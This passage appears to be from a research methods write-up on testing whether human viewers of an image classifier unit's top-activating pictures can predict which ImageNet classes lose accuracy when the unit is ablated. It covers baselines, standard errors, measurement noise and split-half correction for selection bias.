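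- **The most fragile classes.** The same five classes for every unit, chosen because they lose the most accuracy on average when other units of the layer are removed. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* notes that some classes suffer more than others from lesions in a given layer, so this baseline could do well without any information about the unit.
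- **The labels of the top images.** A program names the classes that occur most often among the pictures. If viewers do no better, they have only read off the labels.
- **Mean activation per class.** The five classes on which the unit is most active.
- **The first-order estimate**, compared with the margin of each image.

If viewers predict the harmed classes better than simply naming the fragile classes does, but no better than mean activation does, the pictures contain information about the damage, but less than a table of mean activations. If mean activation predicts much less accurately than the first-order estimate, the missing information is mainly in the outgoing weights and margins.

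Viewers may tend to name fragile classes whatever pictures they see, for example by choosing classes that look easy to confuse. To check this, researchers can score the viewers' answers for one unit against the damage from removing another. Any accuracy that remains after this swap does not come from the unit's pictures.

Precision depends more on the number of units than on the number of viewers. With 100 units and one answer for each, a hit rate of 40% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6 / 100}$, or about 5 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 50%. Asking more people about the same 100 units gives a more precise hit rate for those units, but it does not show how people would do on others.

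### Noise in the measured damage

ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so each image accounts for 2 percentage points of a class's accuracy. The drop on those 50 images is exact, but it only estimates how much the class depends on the unit, because another 50 images would give a somewhat different drop.

Suppose a lesion causes an average of 2% of the images in each of 1,000 classes to change from correctly to incorrectly classified, and another 2% to change the other way, more or less at random. One class also has a real loss of accuracy. The table gives rough chances that this class shows the largest measured drop, with ties broken at random.

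| Images per class | Real loss | Chance of showing the largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 points | 1 in 6 |
| 200 | 6 points | 7 in 10 |
| 50 | 20 points | 9 in 10 |

With 50 images and a real loss of 6 points, a forecast that always named the right class would be marked wrong five times out of six. Low hit rates can therefore come from the measurement as well as the forecast. This is another reason to prefer the share of damage found, which doesn't depend on identifying a single worst class.

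Researchers will also tend to overestimate the largest drop if they choose the worst class and measure its drop on the same images. They can avoid this by choosing the class on one half of the images and measuring its drop on the other half, as Prince and colleagues did. For example, if the same random changes occurred with no real loss in any class, and each half had 25 images per class, each image would be worth 4 points. The worst class would typically seem to lose 12 or 16 points on the half used to choose it, but would lose nothing on average on the other half.

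In the share of damage found, only the worst classes $W$ need this treatment. The viewers named their classes before anyone measured the damage, so chance is as likely to lower the measured drops on those classes as to raise them, and the researchers can measure those drops on all 50 images. If they also chose $W$ and measured its drops on the same 50 images, the denominator would be too large and the viewers would look worse than they are.

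Splitting leaves fewer images for choosing $W$, so the researchers will more often miss the classes that are harmed most. They can swap the two halves and average the results, which uses every image but does not make either choice of $W$ more reliable. They could instead choose $W$ on the training images, about 1,000 per class in ImageNet. However, a network usually has wider margins on images it was trained on, so some classes that are fragile on new photographs may look safe on the training images. New labelled photographs would avoid both problems.
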